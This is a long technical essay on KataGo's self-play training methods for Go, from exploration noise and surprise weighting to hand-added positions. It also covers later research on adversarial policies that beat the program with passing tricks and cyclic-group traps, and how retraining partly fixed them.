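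For ordinary games, KataGo draws the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, truncated at 4 and 10. In 5% of games it uses a standard deviation of 10 instead. Most games therefore stay close to fair, but the network also learns from a few with large advantages.

KataGo also varies the rules between games, using either the ordinary superko rule or a version that forbids a repeated board position only if the same player is to move as before. It randomly allows or forbids players to capture their own stones.

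At first, 37.5% of games used the 19×19 board, and Wu raised this to 50% after two days. The other games used boards from 9×9 to 18×18, and larger boards were more common. The network receives the rules and komi as inputs, so one set of weights can handle all the combinations.

Wu later added another kind of uneven game. The January 2020 forum post *KataGo new run* described a small amount of training in which a side with a larger search budget plays one with a smaller budget. The stronger side starts behind, either by giving handicap stones or through an unfavourable komi. The network's input includes which side it is playing, and it learns to play aggressively with the larger budget and more solidly with the smaller one.

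### Games that look decided

KataGo never resigns during self-play, so every game has a final board. To save time, it reduces the search once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row. It also keeps fewer of the training records. With p as the losing side's estimated chance, the program keeps a record with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{p}{0.05}$$

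At 5% it keeps every record, at 1% it keeps 28%, and near zero it keeps one in ten.

Recording fewer positions makes sense when the estimate is right, because a decided game adds little useful training data. But if KataGo wrongly gives a player a 99% chance of winning while that player's largest group is doomed, the rule would discard nearly three quarters of the positions before the capture, even though they are valuable training examples. Full recording resumes when the search detects the danger, which may be only a few moves before the capture. Wu doesn't discuss this case, and its effect on training is unknown.

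### Forced visits and target pruning

Dirichlet noise can give an unlikely move its first visit, but a bad first value estimate may then end the investigation. KataGo's remedy is a minimum number of visits for every root move that has received at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{2\,P(a)\,N_{\text{total}}}$$

P(a) is the prior after the noise, and N_total is the number of visits to all root moves so far. Whenever a move has fewer visits than this minimum, the search selects it next, whatever its value.

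For a move with a prior of 2.5% in a 600-visit search, the minimum number of visits is √(2 × 0.025 × 600), or about 5.5, so the move gets five or six. These are spread over the search, since the minimum reaches two after 80 visits and five after 500. Under the ordinary PUCT rule, the same move would get at most one visit if its value were 0.5 below the leading move's.

KataGo also gives an untried move its first visit sooner than AlphaGo Zero does. During self-play, it drops its usual penalty for untried moves at the root and starts them at the position's average value. If the leading move has a prior of 60% and a value near that average, a move with a prior of 2.5% gets its first visit within about 40 search passes. AlphaGo Zero needs about 170 when the position is worth +0.3.

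The number of forced visits grows with the square root of the search length, so a search ten times as long forces only about three times as many. Wu reports that the rule adds no more than a few percent to the total on average.

But most moves that the noise promotes are bad, and the forced visits would otherwise enter the policy target and train the network to give those moves more probability. KataGo therefore prunes the visit counts after the search. It removes visits from every move except the most visited one, up to the number that were forced, but stops before a move's PUCT score would reach that of the most visited move. Both scores use the final value estimates. If a move is left with only one visit, KataGo removes that too.

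Suppose the leading move has a prior of 0.60 and 530 of the 600 visits, and a second move has a prior of 0.025 and six visits. If the second move's value is 0.5 below the leading move's, pruning removes all six visits. If it is 0.2 below, two remain, and if it is 0.1 below, five remain. The resulting target is close to what the search would have produced if it had used the final values from the start. Pruning can therefore also remove unforced visits to a move that turned out worse than it first looked.

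KataGo uses the pruned visit counts both as the policy target and to choose its move, so the forced visits let the search explore a bad move without making the program more likely to play it.

Wu also favours removing even small amounts of probability from bad moves because they can upset the order of the unlikely moves. That order matters when the most likely moves fail and the search has to look at many alternatives. In one position Wu shows, the network gives one unlikely move a probability of about 0.0002 and a worse one about 0.00001. Wu thinks pruning may be why the unlikely moves follow a sensible order, but there was no comparison with a network trained without it.

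If six visits don't search deeply enough to show that a move is good, KataGo can prune those visits just as it would for a bad move. The move's policy target is then zero, as if the search had never tried it.

To measure the benefit of forced visits and pruning, Wu did a shorter training run without them. It reached an Elo rating of 1276, against 1329 for the full method. The 53-point gap corresponds to a score of about 58% for the stronger program. Wu estimates that the techniques speed up training by a factor of about 1.25. The test removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. It also measures strength in normal games rather than the number of blind spots.

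Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, still used forced root visits and pruning in a chess program that learned from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Many design choices contributed to that program's final strength, so it doesn't measure the effect of this method alone.

### Fast and full searches

KataGo performs a full search on a random 25% of turns and a fast search on the other 75%. Full searches initially used 600 visits and fast searches 100. After two days of the main run, Wu raised these numbers to 1,000 and 200. Only the full searches produce training records. The fast searches use neither Dirichlet noise nor forced visits, because they are meant to play reasonable moves and finish the game with little computation.

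The scheme addresses the shortage of game results. With the initial settings, an average turn uses 225 visits instead of 600, so the same amount of search completes about 2.7 times as many games. It produces a third fewer policy targets, because each one now takes 900 visits, counting the fast searches.

The effect on coverage is mixed. More games reach more positions, but the noise is added on only one turn in four. If noise leads to a certain Go move in 3% of full searches, it does so on less than 1% of all turns. On turns without noise, the search uses the network's unaltered priors and a small budget, so it is more likely to miss a surprising move by either side. The stored policy targets all come from searches with noise, so the scheme doesn't reduce noise's influence on them.

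In the paper's first version, from February 2019, Wu compared the mixed scheme with fixed budgets of 200 and 600 visits. Learning was much slower with either fixed budget. At 600 visits, training on a larger window of past data made up part of the difference. Wu had tuned the other settings for the mixed scheme, so the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage.

The scheme did not help in Braun's chess experiments. Braun searched a quarter of moves with 600 visits and the rest with 150. The 150-visit searches took 43% of the visits but produced no main training records. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so the extra finished games were less useful. The mixture also left the graphics processors underused, because the fast searches finished early and too few full ones remained to fill each batch. Braun went back to giving every recorded move the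 same visit budget.

### How much the varied games helped

Wu's tests of individual techniques did not include the random openings, the side positions or the early forks. Wu thinks the game randomization probably had a limited effect on strength and learning speed, apart from supplying the minimum randomness that self-play needs. In a later experiment with Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling found that KataGo's openings and branches improved AlphaZero's learning only marginally.

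Wu directly tested one kind of variety, the mix of board sizes, by training a program only on 19×19 boards for the February 2019 version. It learned slightly more slowly at first than the program trained on all sizes, but became slightly stronger on 19×19, and the gap grew with time. Wu suggests this is likely because the network has limited capacity, and training on all sizes uses some of it for playing well on small boards.

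These judgements concern strength against other programs under normal conditions, and KataGo's own test of new networks has the same focus. A candidate must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network before it takes over self-play. For those games, Wu turns off the noise, random openings, handicaps and branches, and fixes the komi at 7.5. A network that has improved only at punishing strange moves would gain little in this test, because its opponent seldom plays them.

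Wu wanted to make KataGo more useful for reviewing amateur games and for handicap play. For the same reason, the training hides part of the move history in some records, so that the network can judge positions people set up by hand. KataGo could improve greatly in these uses even if its match strength changed little. Testing this would require comparing a network trained with side positions to one trained without them, using positions from human games with known answers. Wu's paper doesn't include this comparison.

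## 2019–2021: looking for the moves that noise missed

KataGo's method notes include positions in which the network assigns the correct move a very low policy prior. In three of them, the prior is 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%, whereas an even split among 250 legal moves would give each move 0.4%. Even so, each of the three moves has a higher prior than almost every other legal move in its position.

A search guided by the network's own priors rarely tries such moves. During self-play, KataGo starts an untried root move at the position's average value, so the move gets a visit once its bonus exceeds the leading move's. If the leading move has a prior of 60% and a value close to that average, the move at 0.11% gets its first visit only after the leader has had about 545. The move at 0.03% gets one after about 2,000, and the move at 0.008% after about 7,500. KataGo's full searches in the 2019 run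 had at most 1,000 visits, so the latter two moves would get none. The move at 0.11% might get one visit, which target pruning then removes.

Dirichlet noise can raise such a prior to 2.5% or more, but in its original form it treats every legal move alike. On an empty 19×19 board, it raises any given move's prior by more than 2.5 percentage points in only about 0.6% of searches. Most of the visits it adds go to moves that correctly had low priors.

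### Aiming the noise

Later versions of KataGo use shaped noise, which favours moves like the three in the notes. The total concentration stays at 10.83. KataGo spreads half of it evenly over the legal moves and places the other half on moves whose priors, though small, stand out from the rest:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{10.83}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K} + s(a)\right)$$

Here K is the number of legal moves, and s(a) is move a's share of the second half. The shares add up to one, and a move that doesn't stand out has a share of zero.

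Suppose 20 of the 361 moves on an empty board stand out and share the second half equally. Each one's concentration rises from 0.03 to about 0.29, while each other move's falls to 0.015. Under the Dirichlet distribution, the chance that the noise raises any particular one of the 20 by more than 2.5 percentage points increases from 0.6% to about 7%. For each of the other moves, it drops to about 0.3%.

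Shaped noise works if the network has learned enough about good shapes to rank an overlooked move above the obviously bad ones. If the network ranks the move at the very bottom, the search tries it half as often as it would with unshaped noise. A move whose first value estimates are poor still gets only a few visits.

KataGo's developers never validated shaped noise in a controlled run. The evidence for it is a set of examples in which missed moves rank fairly high, but these don't establish how many missed moves rank that high.

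### Flattening the priors

Noise changes the priors at random. The root policy temperature changes them in the same direction every time, by flattening them before the search begins:

$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

When T is above 1, probability shifts from likely moves to unlikely ones. Wu set T to 1.03 in KataGo's 2019 run. Later runs start each game with T at 1.25 and lower it to 1.1 as the game goes on.

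The flattening counters a loop that can remove good moves even when the search makes no serious mistake. If two moves are equally good, the search divides its visits between them in proportion to their priors, and training copies that division back into the priors, so a move that gained a higher prior by accident keeps it. If the search rates one move very slightly worse, its prior shrinks with every round of training until it disappears.

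With T above 1, the gap between two equal moves shrinks instead. If one prior is R times the other, the ratio after a round is the Tth root of R. For a move that looks slightly worse, the flattening raises its prior and the search lowers it again, and the prior settles where the two effects cancel. Let r be the worse move's prior divided by the leading move's, d the difference in value, and B the leading move's remaining bonus at the end of the search. The approximation used earlier for visit counts then gives

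$$r = \left(\frac{B}{B+d}\right)^{T/(T-1)}$$

The table uses B = 0.03, which is typical of an 800-visit search. It assumes the network learns the visit distribution perfectly in each round, and it leaves out the noise.

| Root policy temperature | Gap between equal moves after ten rounds, from 100 to 1 | Prior of a move rated 0.01 worse, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 to 1 | falls towards zero |
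| 1.03 | 31 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 1.1 | 6 to 1 | 4% |
| 1.25 | 1.6 to 1 | 24% |

A value difference of 0.01 is half a percentage point in the chance of winning, so a strong player might choose between these moves by taste. At a difference of 0.05, the share at a temperature of 1.1 is only 0.002%. The temperature therefore preserves alternatives when their search values are nearly equal. It does much less for a blind spot, such as a move at 0.03% beside a favourite at 60%, where a temperature of 1.1 reduces the ratio between them from 2,000 to about 1,000.

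Wu credits the idea to SAI, the Go program whose self-play games branch with a new komi. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) describe in *SAI* how they trained it for the 9×9 board. They built it on Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero. Such programs were believed to settle on a fixed opening sequence that might be slightly inferior, and the team had seen training with few visits get stuck on a wrong sequence on a 7×7 board. They therefore used a policy temperature above 1, searched the initial position more deeply, and in one of two training runs tried capping each move at 75% of the visits.

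The two runs ended with different preferred first moves, and these preferences shifted slowly during training. But the fair komi came out at 7 points in both, so the openings may be about equally good. Morandin and colleagues applied the measures together and didn't run a comparison without them, so the effect of the temperature is unknown.

SAI also has a way to limit the damage from sampled blunders. It samples the first 25 moves of each game, and if one of them is a blunder, it discards the positions before that move from the training data. It keeps the positions after the blunder because the result of the game is still a fair label for them. The team tried several definitions of a blunder. Any definition relies on the program's evaluations, so if a good move were misclassified as a blunder, the positions before it would be discarded too.

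### Training more on surprises

Noise and temperature affect what the search looks at. Surprise weighting affects what the network learns from afterwards, by repeating the positions in which the search disagreed most with the prior. The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy target π and the prior P:

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and large when the search puts many visits on a move that the network considered very unlikely. KataGo distributes half of the sampling weight equally among the positions and the other half in proportion to D. With D̄ as the average divergence, a position's weight is

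$$w = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{D}{\bar D}$$

Suppose a game produces 60 training positions. In 59 of them, the search mostly confirms the prior and D is 0.05. In the other, a move with a prior of 0.03% gets 90% of the visits, which makes D about 7. That position gets a weight of about 22 and the others get about 0.65 each, so it is used in training about 33 times as often as any other position from that game.

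If the noise gives the same move only five visits out of 800, the move adds about 0.02 to D, too little to make the position stand out. If the move gets no visits, or target pruning removes them, it adds nothing. Surprise weighting can therefore speed up learning after a search has found a good move, but it can't help the search find one. It also repeats the search's mistakes, because a wrong conclusion that contradicts the prior produces as high a divergence as a correct one.

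KataGo's developers found surprise weighting in the second half of 2019. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's early runs, describes it as a mild improvement and mentions plans to include it in the next major run. That run began in December 2019 and passed the June program's final strength in about two weeks, compared with 19 days for the June run. KataGo's developers estimate that the new run learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently. Many changes contributed to this difference, so it doesn't show how much surprise weighting helped.

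### One week on a single problem

Before the December run, Wu tried a more direct way of changing which positions training covered, using the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Fights between large groups fill the whole board, and an early choice can decide the outcome a hundred moves later.

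The problem centres on a rare formation called a hanezeki. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes it as a string of more than a dozen stones with one liberty left. The opponent could capture the string at once, but doing so at the wrong moment loses a larger race in which each side is trying to capture the other's stones first. A program trained on ordinary games has learned to treat such a string as effectively captured. According to Jane Street, earlier programs, including the June version of KataGo, failed almost completely on the problem.

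Wu trained KataGo on it for one week on 28 graphics processors, starting from the strongest June network. The self-play method stayed much the same, with surprise weighting added. The main difference was where the games began:

| Start of the game | Share of all games |
|---|---|
| First position of the problem | about 12% |
| Positions from variations of the problem | about 58% |
| Empty board, as in ordinary training | 30% |

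The variations came from earlier human solutions and from lines that KataGo preferred in the first days of the run. The program received only the positions, without human judgments about who was winning or which move was best. Ordinary games, included to keep it good at normal Go, made up half of the games at first. Games that start from the problem are shorter because the board is already partly full, so each produces less data, and Wu soon raised their share to 70%.

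Wu made later positions in the collected variations exponentially less likely to be chosen, so that each turn number came up about equally often. Variations branch at every move, so choosing positions evenly would have produced nearly all of them from the end of a line, where little is left to play.

The goal of the problem is to get the best possible score, but self-play normally rewards only winning. Wu therefore set the komi in each game to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, plus a small random amount with a standard deviation of one point. A one-point mistake could then lose the game. Wu also halved the window of past training data so that the new positions would fill it sooner.

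During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and changing its preference among them. It found the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution, only in the last few days. By the end it could distinguish differences of a single liberty in the main fights, confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and appeared to refute a few side variations in their analysis. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, whereas KataGo had White winning by one or two.

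In a few lines, the program's estimates were still far from those it reached after playing the line out. In others, it still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move, many times more than were used in the searches that produced its training data.

The run suggests that the network could learn these positions and had lacked examples of them. The experiment was informal and had no second run for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the human variations helped. Jane Street leaves open whether a program that always started from the problem's first position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

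In the post, the developers also linked the problem to a wider tendency of strong Go programs to misjudge large fights and certain unusual shapes, even in ordinary games. They noted that people sometimes play those positions better. They suspected a connection with two general issues in reinforcement learning, the robustness of learned models and "insufficient exploration of certain strategies", and saw similar failings in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Training on one problem had overcome the weakness only for that problem, and the developers asked whether a more general remedy exists.

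Volunteers continued the training for months. The website Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2021) examines a new version that one of them, Friday9i, produced in December 2020. This version found a resource for White that the analysts had missed. But if Black delayed the guzumi, the analysts could still trick the program with a line that leads to three kos at once. Friday9i then trained it further on that position. By February 2022, after about eleven months of training in total, the main line ran to 205 moves and ended with White ahead by one point. Wu told Go Magic that, for a time, people and the program together analysed the problem slightly better than either did alone.

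Wu later used a similar approach for the whole 9×9 game. The main network's assessment of 9×9 openings kept changing, so Wu trained a specialized version for several months on games that began from a wide variety of positions. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes it as much stronger than the main networks on that board. Its evaluations of many side variations were still doubtful.

### Start positions and hint positions

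A network trained for one problem is little help in reviewing an ordinary game. In the last 40 days of the run that ended in June 2020, KataGo's developers added outside positions to the main training in smaller amounts. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a release from that period, reports using 5% to 10% human and other external data.

The developers used these positions in two ways. A start position is where a self-play game begins, and both sides then play as usual. A hint position also comes with a particular move. When the search begins there, KataGo always adds noise to that move and searches it more deeply than it otherwise would.

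Ordinary noise can help the program find a good move that the network overlooks only if the position occurs in a game and the noise substantially raises the move's prior. On an empty 19×19 board, the noise raises a given move's prior that much in only about one search in 170. A hint guarantees both conditions, and the deeper search makes the program less likely to reject the move because of a bad first value estimate.

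KataGo takes its policy target from the search and its value target from its own play, so a hinted move that the search rejects has little effect on the priors. A program that learned from human games would instead train its network to copy the move.

Hints therefore help with one kind of error, as Wu explained in *KataGo v1.4* (2020), a forum thread by Uberdude, johnsmith and Vargo. They reveal moves that a human player has demonstrated and that KataGo would rate highly if it searched them deeply enough. If the network also misjudges the positions that follow, a deeper search may still reject the move. Wu added that "plenty of embarrassing blind spots remain".

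The positions come from game records in SGF, the standard file format for Go games. KataGo includes a developer command, dataminesgfs, for extracting them. A record may contain hundreds of moves, most of which the program already predicts. Going by Wu's explanation, the useful moves are those that a normal search misses but a longer search rates as good.

Bugs in the code that handles start and hint positions can change a program's training data unnoticed. KataGo's *Releases* lists one in June 2020, when self-play ignored the board size stored with a start position. A January 2023 release corrected the turn numbers KataGo calculated when generating start and hint positions from game records that begin with stones already on the board.

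### The Flying Dagger

The developers also trained these networks on the Flying Dagger, a joseki named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting and one of the most complicated corner sequences in modern Go. An overlooked move deep in such a sequence can reverse the evaluation of all the moves before it.

If the network misjudges a move late in a sequence, the program may avoid the whole sequence and never correct the error. Starting games inside the sequence adds those positions to the training data, whether or not the program would choose to enter it.

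According to KataGo's release note, the new networks should understand the joseki significantly better, though still imperfectly. Wu wrote in the forum thread that KataGo now often seemed to avoid it. Avoiding it may be correct, but ordinary games would then supply few new examples. Because KataGo trains on a moving window of recent games, the network might gradually forget what it had learned unless games continued to start from positions in the joseki.

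Another user asked whether the human records would have taught KataGo other complicated joseki. Wu expected no large effect on any particular one, and thought the main benefit might be a general familiarity with shapes from human games that rarely arise in self-play.

### What the outside positions did to playing strength

KataGo's developers rated the networks before and after the change in a pool of test games at 1,200 visits per move. The networks come in three sizes, each named after its number of blocks (groups of layers).

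| Network | Day 117, no outside positions | Day 145.5, with outside positions | Day 157, after lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | 1529 | 1539 | 1645 |
| 30 blocks | 1643 | 1648 | 1908 |
| 40 blocks | 1687 | 1690 | 1919 |

In the four weeks with outside positions, the ratings rose by between 3 and 10 points. KataGo's developers put the uncertainty of comparisons between such networks at about 15 points, so the networks may not have improved at all. Over roughly the three weeks before day 117, the 40-block network had gained 74 points and the 30-block network 24. The slowdown may have had causes other than the outside positions, since progress can also slow late in a run. The large gains at the end came from lowering the learning rate, which makes the updates to the network smaller and less noisy.

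The developers called the experimental results mixed. They suggested that a network might even become slightly weaker against itself, because it has to use some of its capacity for shapes that rarely occur in its own games.

Vargo's test games in the forum thread slightly favored the new networks instead. At one second per move, the new 20-block network beat the old one 50 games to 40, the 30-block network won 28 to 22, and the 40-block network won 16 to 14. In total, the new networks won 94 of 170 games, or 55%, a result that two equally strong programs could easily produce by chance.

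The opponents in both sets of games were other KataGo networks, which rarely enter the positions that the new training covered, so neither set tests whether the outside positions served their purpose.

A later example separates playing strength from the repair of blind spots more clearly. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists a network that competitive users tuned privately in 2024 and released in April 2025. In normal games, it was about as strong as that month's official networks, or slightly stronger. But the page warns that it may handle particular blind spots less well than newer official networks, because the official run kept training on them through 2025.

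### The 2021 fix to self-play variety

After the 2020 run, KataGo began a public run in November of that year, in which volunteers generate games on their own computers. In 2021, version 1.8.2 fixed the fault described earlier, in which the same komi was used both to set up the board and to play the game.

KataGo's release note also lists improvements to dataminesgfs and some kinds of training game that the komi randomization had missed. The new version did not change playing strength. Its benefits would appear only as volunteers installed it, and the developers planned further changes to increase opening variety once most volunteers had upgraded.

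KataGo kept improving despite the fault, and ratings from games between its own networks would not reveal it, since all of them learned from similar data. To find it, the developers had to suspect a lack of variety and look for the cause.

### Who finds the missing moves

According to KataGo's training site, the public run had produced 106 million training games and 5.4 billion training records by November 2026. A type of position that appears once in a million records would have appeared about 5,400 times, compared with 240 in the 2019 run. Even so, the developers have continued to add positions by hand.

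Self-play programs depend partly on users to find the moves that exploration noise misses. Lantz's *go lives* describes a chat server for computer Go whose members look for positions that KataGo misreads, often very complicated fights over whether a group lives, so that the program can train on them.

Surprise weighting, start positions and hints all require that a search or a person has already found the missed move. Shaped noise requires only that the network rank the move above most others. None of these methods deals well with a move that the network ranks near the bottom, the search rejects after a few visits, and no one has pointed out. In December 2022, KataGo's main run began to use positions with cyclic groups. They were written by hand and, as *Adversarial policies in Go* explains, derived from attacks on the program.

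## 2022–2026: attacks on KataGo and training on the attacked positions

In December 2022, KataGo began training on cyclic positions from an adversary's games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had trained this adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. By then KataGo had trained for years with noise, random openings, side positions, forked games and positions from human play. Ordinary matches test that training only on positions that arise from good play, while the adversary could steer toward the positions KataGo misjudged most.

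### How the adversary learned

The adversary started from a random network and trained much as AlphaZero does, but it played every game against the victim and learned only from its own turns. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. The team could run the victim's network on any position but did not use its weights.

The main change was in the adversary's search. A normal tree search uses one network for both sides, so if that network undervalues a trap, the search won't favor the moves that set it. The adversary's search instead draws the victim's replies from the victim's own policy prior. If that prior gives the escape from a trap a low probability, the search rates the trap highly and the adversary plays it.

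A random network would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little about winning. The team therefore trained the adversary against early, weaker versions of KataGo first, then moved to later versions and larger visit budgets as its win rate rose. Wang and colleagues estimated that this training took a total of about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later lowered the figure to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

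### A trick with passing

The team's first adversary exploited the way a game ends under Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. The game stops when both players pass, and every stone still on the board counts as alive, whereas human players would first agree to remove the dead ones. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across KataGo's much larger area. Those stones were dead, but the empty points around them counted for neither player until KataGo captured them. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary passed in reply and won on points.

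This attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its final move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, although a pass by the adversary would make it lose by about 86. The adversary's network had trained on such endings and predicted them accurately, so a network of this type can learn to do so. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play had included no similar endings.

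Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that people normally remove dead stones before scoring, so by ordinary standards the adversary lost. The objection is fair for human Go, but KataGo had trained under rules that score the board with dead stones still on it, and its prediction was wrong under those rules.

The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with only eight visits, and to 0% with 32. A hand-written rule against early passing also made the adversary lose every game.

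### The cyclic trap

When the team repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place, the adversary found a different weakness. About 40% of the way through training, it was winning by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, after surrounding them with kos and loose stones. This beat KataGo without search but almost never worked at 4,096 visits. Later it attacked cyclic groups instead, and near the end of training it also began to beat KataGo with search.

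Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. Its estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group, which a strong player would consider dead, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group while taking most of the centre, and the surrounding stones joined into a closed loop. From move 74, the adversary surrounded the loop from outside, taking more than 100 moves to do so.

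Until White's move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and move 189 made the capture unavoidable.

The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%.

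The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and on a public Go server it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, and an amateur without that weakness beats it easily.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, picked ten positions from games KataGo lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each showing KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten at 1,600 visits, but at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. The finished adversary had trained against larger searches and set traps that were harder to see. In five positions from its games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose the losing move after a billion visits.

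Pelrine also learned the attack from the game records and carried it out without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the public server, and won again after giving it nine handicap stones. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An attack that depended on one exact sequence of moves could not have won these games, so the weakness extends over many positions. Training has to cover enough of them for the network to learn what they have in common.

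### KataGo's predictions in the games it lost

Wang and colleagues also measured how well KataGo predicted the result at each point in a game. They used the cross-entropy error

$$\ell = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where p is KataGo's estimated chance of winning, and y is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. An estimate of 50% gives an error of 0.69 whatever happens. An estimate of 99% gives an error of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses.

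In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's error was above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often fell sharply one move before the capture.

Looking only at lost games could by itself produce a high error, because every confident prediction of a win in those games is wrong. This selection matters little here, since KataGo lost 97% of its games against this adversary at the same number of visits.

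Much of the error, however, comes from positions in which KataGo really was winning. In the game described above, Black could have won at any point up to move 189. Until then, KataGo's estimate was reasonable for the position but predicted its own later play badly. After move 189, KataGo misjudged the position itself, but this second stage is short. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it in 25 games against KataGo with a small search, and an average of 8.4 moves after in 25 games at ten million visits.

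The error curve is still direct evidence of a gap in coverage. In self-play, an opponent that far behind almost never comes back, and the network had not learned from those results that it loses this kind of game.

Comparing nearly identical boards shows more precisely which positions the network misjudges. Wang and colleagues took a position with a doomed cyclic group and swapped the colours of two stones to break the loop. The swap changed neither the score nor which groups could survive, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

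### Errors next to ordinary positions

A cyclic trap takes more than a hundred moves to build, but Lan and colleagues looked for mistakes much closer to normal play. They took positions from real games and added one stone, or one stone of each colour, at points where the addition made no difference. They checked whether a program that had played correctly in the original position would now make an obvious mistake.

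To test whether a stone made no difference, they compared it with a pass. A stone a counts as meaningless in position s if

$$|V(s) - V(F(s,a))| \le \eta$$

Here V is the chance of winning estimated by a strong program with 800 visits, F(s,a) is the board after the stone is added with the same player still to move, and η is a small tolerance. Lan and colleagues also added stones only inside territory that one side already held, so people could easily confirm that the stones were useless.

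By adding two stones, the method made KataGo play a losing move at 50 visits in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. In one example, KataGo correctly captures a large white group, but when two irrelevant stones are added, it saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live. Amateur players who checked a set of these mistakes agreed that 90% were obviously inferior moves.

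A deliberate search found at least one bad variation in 58% of the games. KataGo's error rate on randomly chosen variations would be much lower.

Even so, the result shows that good play in one position doesn't guarantee good play in positions that differ only trivially. Training can't visit all those variations. If a position has 50 points where a stone makes no difference, there are 2,450 ways to add one black and one white stone. KataGo's side positions include single odd moves, but it mostly picks them according to the policy prior, which gives almost no probability to a wasted stone inside settled territory. For nearly all such variations, the network has to rely on what it learned from similar boards.

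Wang and colleagues raise two objections to this test. First, KataGo's network also receives the most recent moves as input, and in the altered record KataGo has just played a pointless move that it would not normally play. Second, no opponent can force KataGo to play that move, and an opponent who could would also be able to make it resign.

Lan and colleagues found that the attack generally became harder as the number of visits increased, and 50 visits is far below the 600 or more that KataGo uses to produce training targets. A larger search can often correct the mistakes they found, which are close to ordinary play. But some cyclic traps, which are far from ordinary play, can't be detected by any practical amount of search.

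### Training on the trap

In mid-December 2022, Wu added positions with cyclic groups to KataGo's official training as start positions and hint positions, which also direct the search to a particular move. Wu chose the positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours making contrasting versions, in which the same group had a different number of liberties or eyes. Training only on dead groups might have taught the network to evaluate every cyclic group as dead.

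About 0.08% of self-play games then involved these positions. Wu wrote at the time that they would see whether "that tiny rate has any effect". By May 2023, the run had produced about 266 million more training records. At 0.08%, about 210,000 of them would have come from these games, but the actual number is probably lower because games that start from a half-full board are shorter and produce fewer records.

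The small share was enough to defeat the original adversary. The adversary had won all 50 games against the last 60-block network from before the change, with that network using 200 visits. It won none of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 1,600 visits, and 5.9% of 2,000 games at a single visit. There was no parallel run without the new positions, but years of random variation had not produced this result, and the adversary's win rate fell only after the positions were added. It fell at about the same pace for networks of several designs.

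Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the newer networks, using about half the compute of its original training. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured a cyclic group, but tended to build the loop near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

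KataGo had learned to handle loops like those in its training data, but not loops in general. The added positions did increase the computation needed for the attack. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that reaching a 90% win rate would have taken about 10,000 days on one graphics processor, compared with about 2,200 for the original adversary. The retrained adversary had also become more specialized, and its win rate against the 2022 version of KataGo dropped from 97% to 56%.

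Wu's public announcement in 2023, which Tseng and colleagues cite, was cautious. It said that KataGo should now be "partially resistant to cyclic groups".

### New attacks on the retrained networks

As Go players online found other kinds of cyclic positions, Wu added those too, and the share of self-play games that started from cyclic positions rose to a few tenths of a percent. By late 2023, about 14% of KataGo's self-play games started from custom positions, which also included the Flying Dagger joseki and positions from human games.

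Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against two of the resulting networks. The December 2023 network had about 3.3 times as much training with cyclic positions as the May 2023 network, measured by the number of records produced since the change. The last column of the table gives the compute used for each adversary as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

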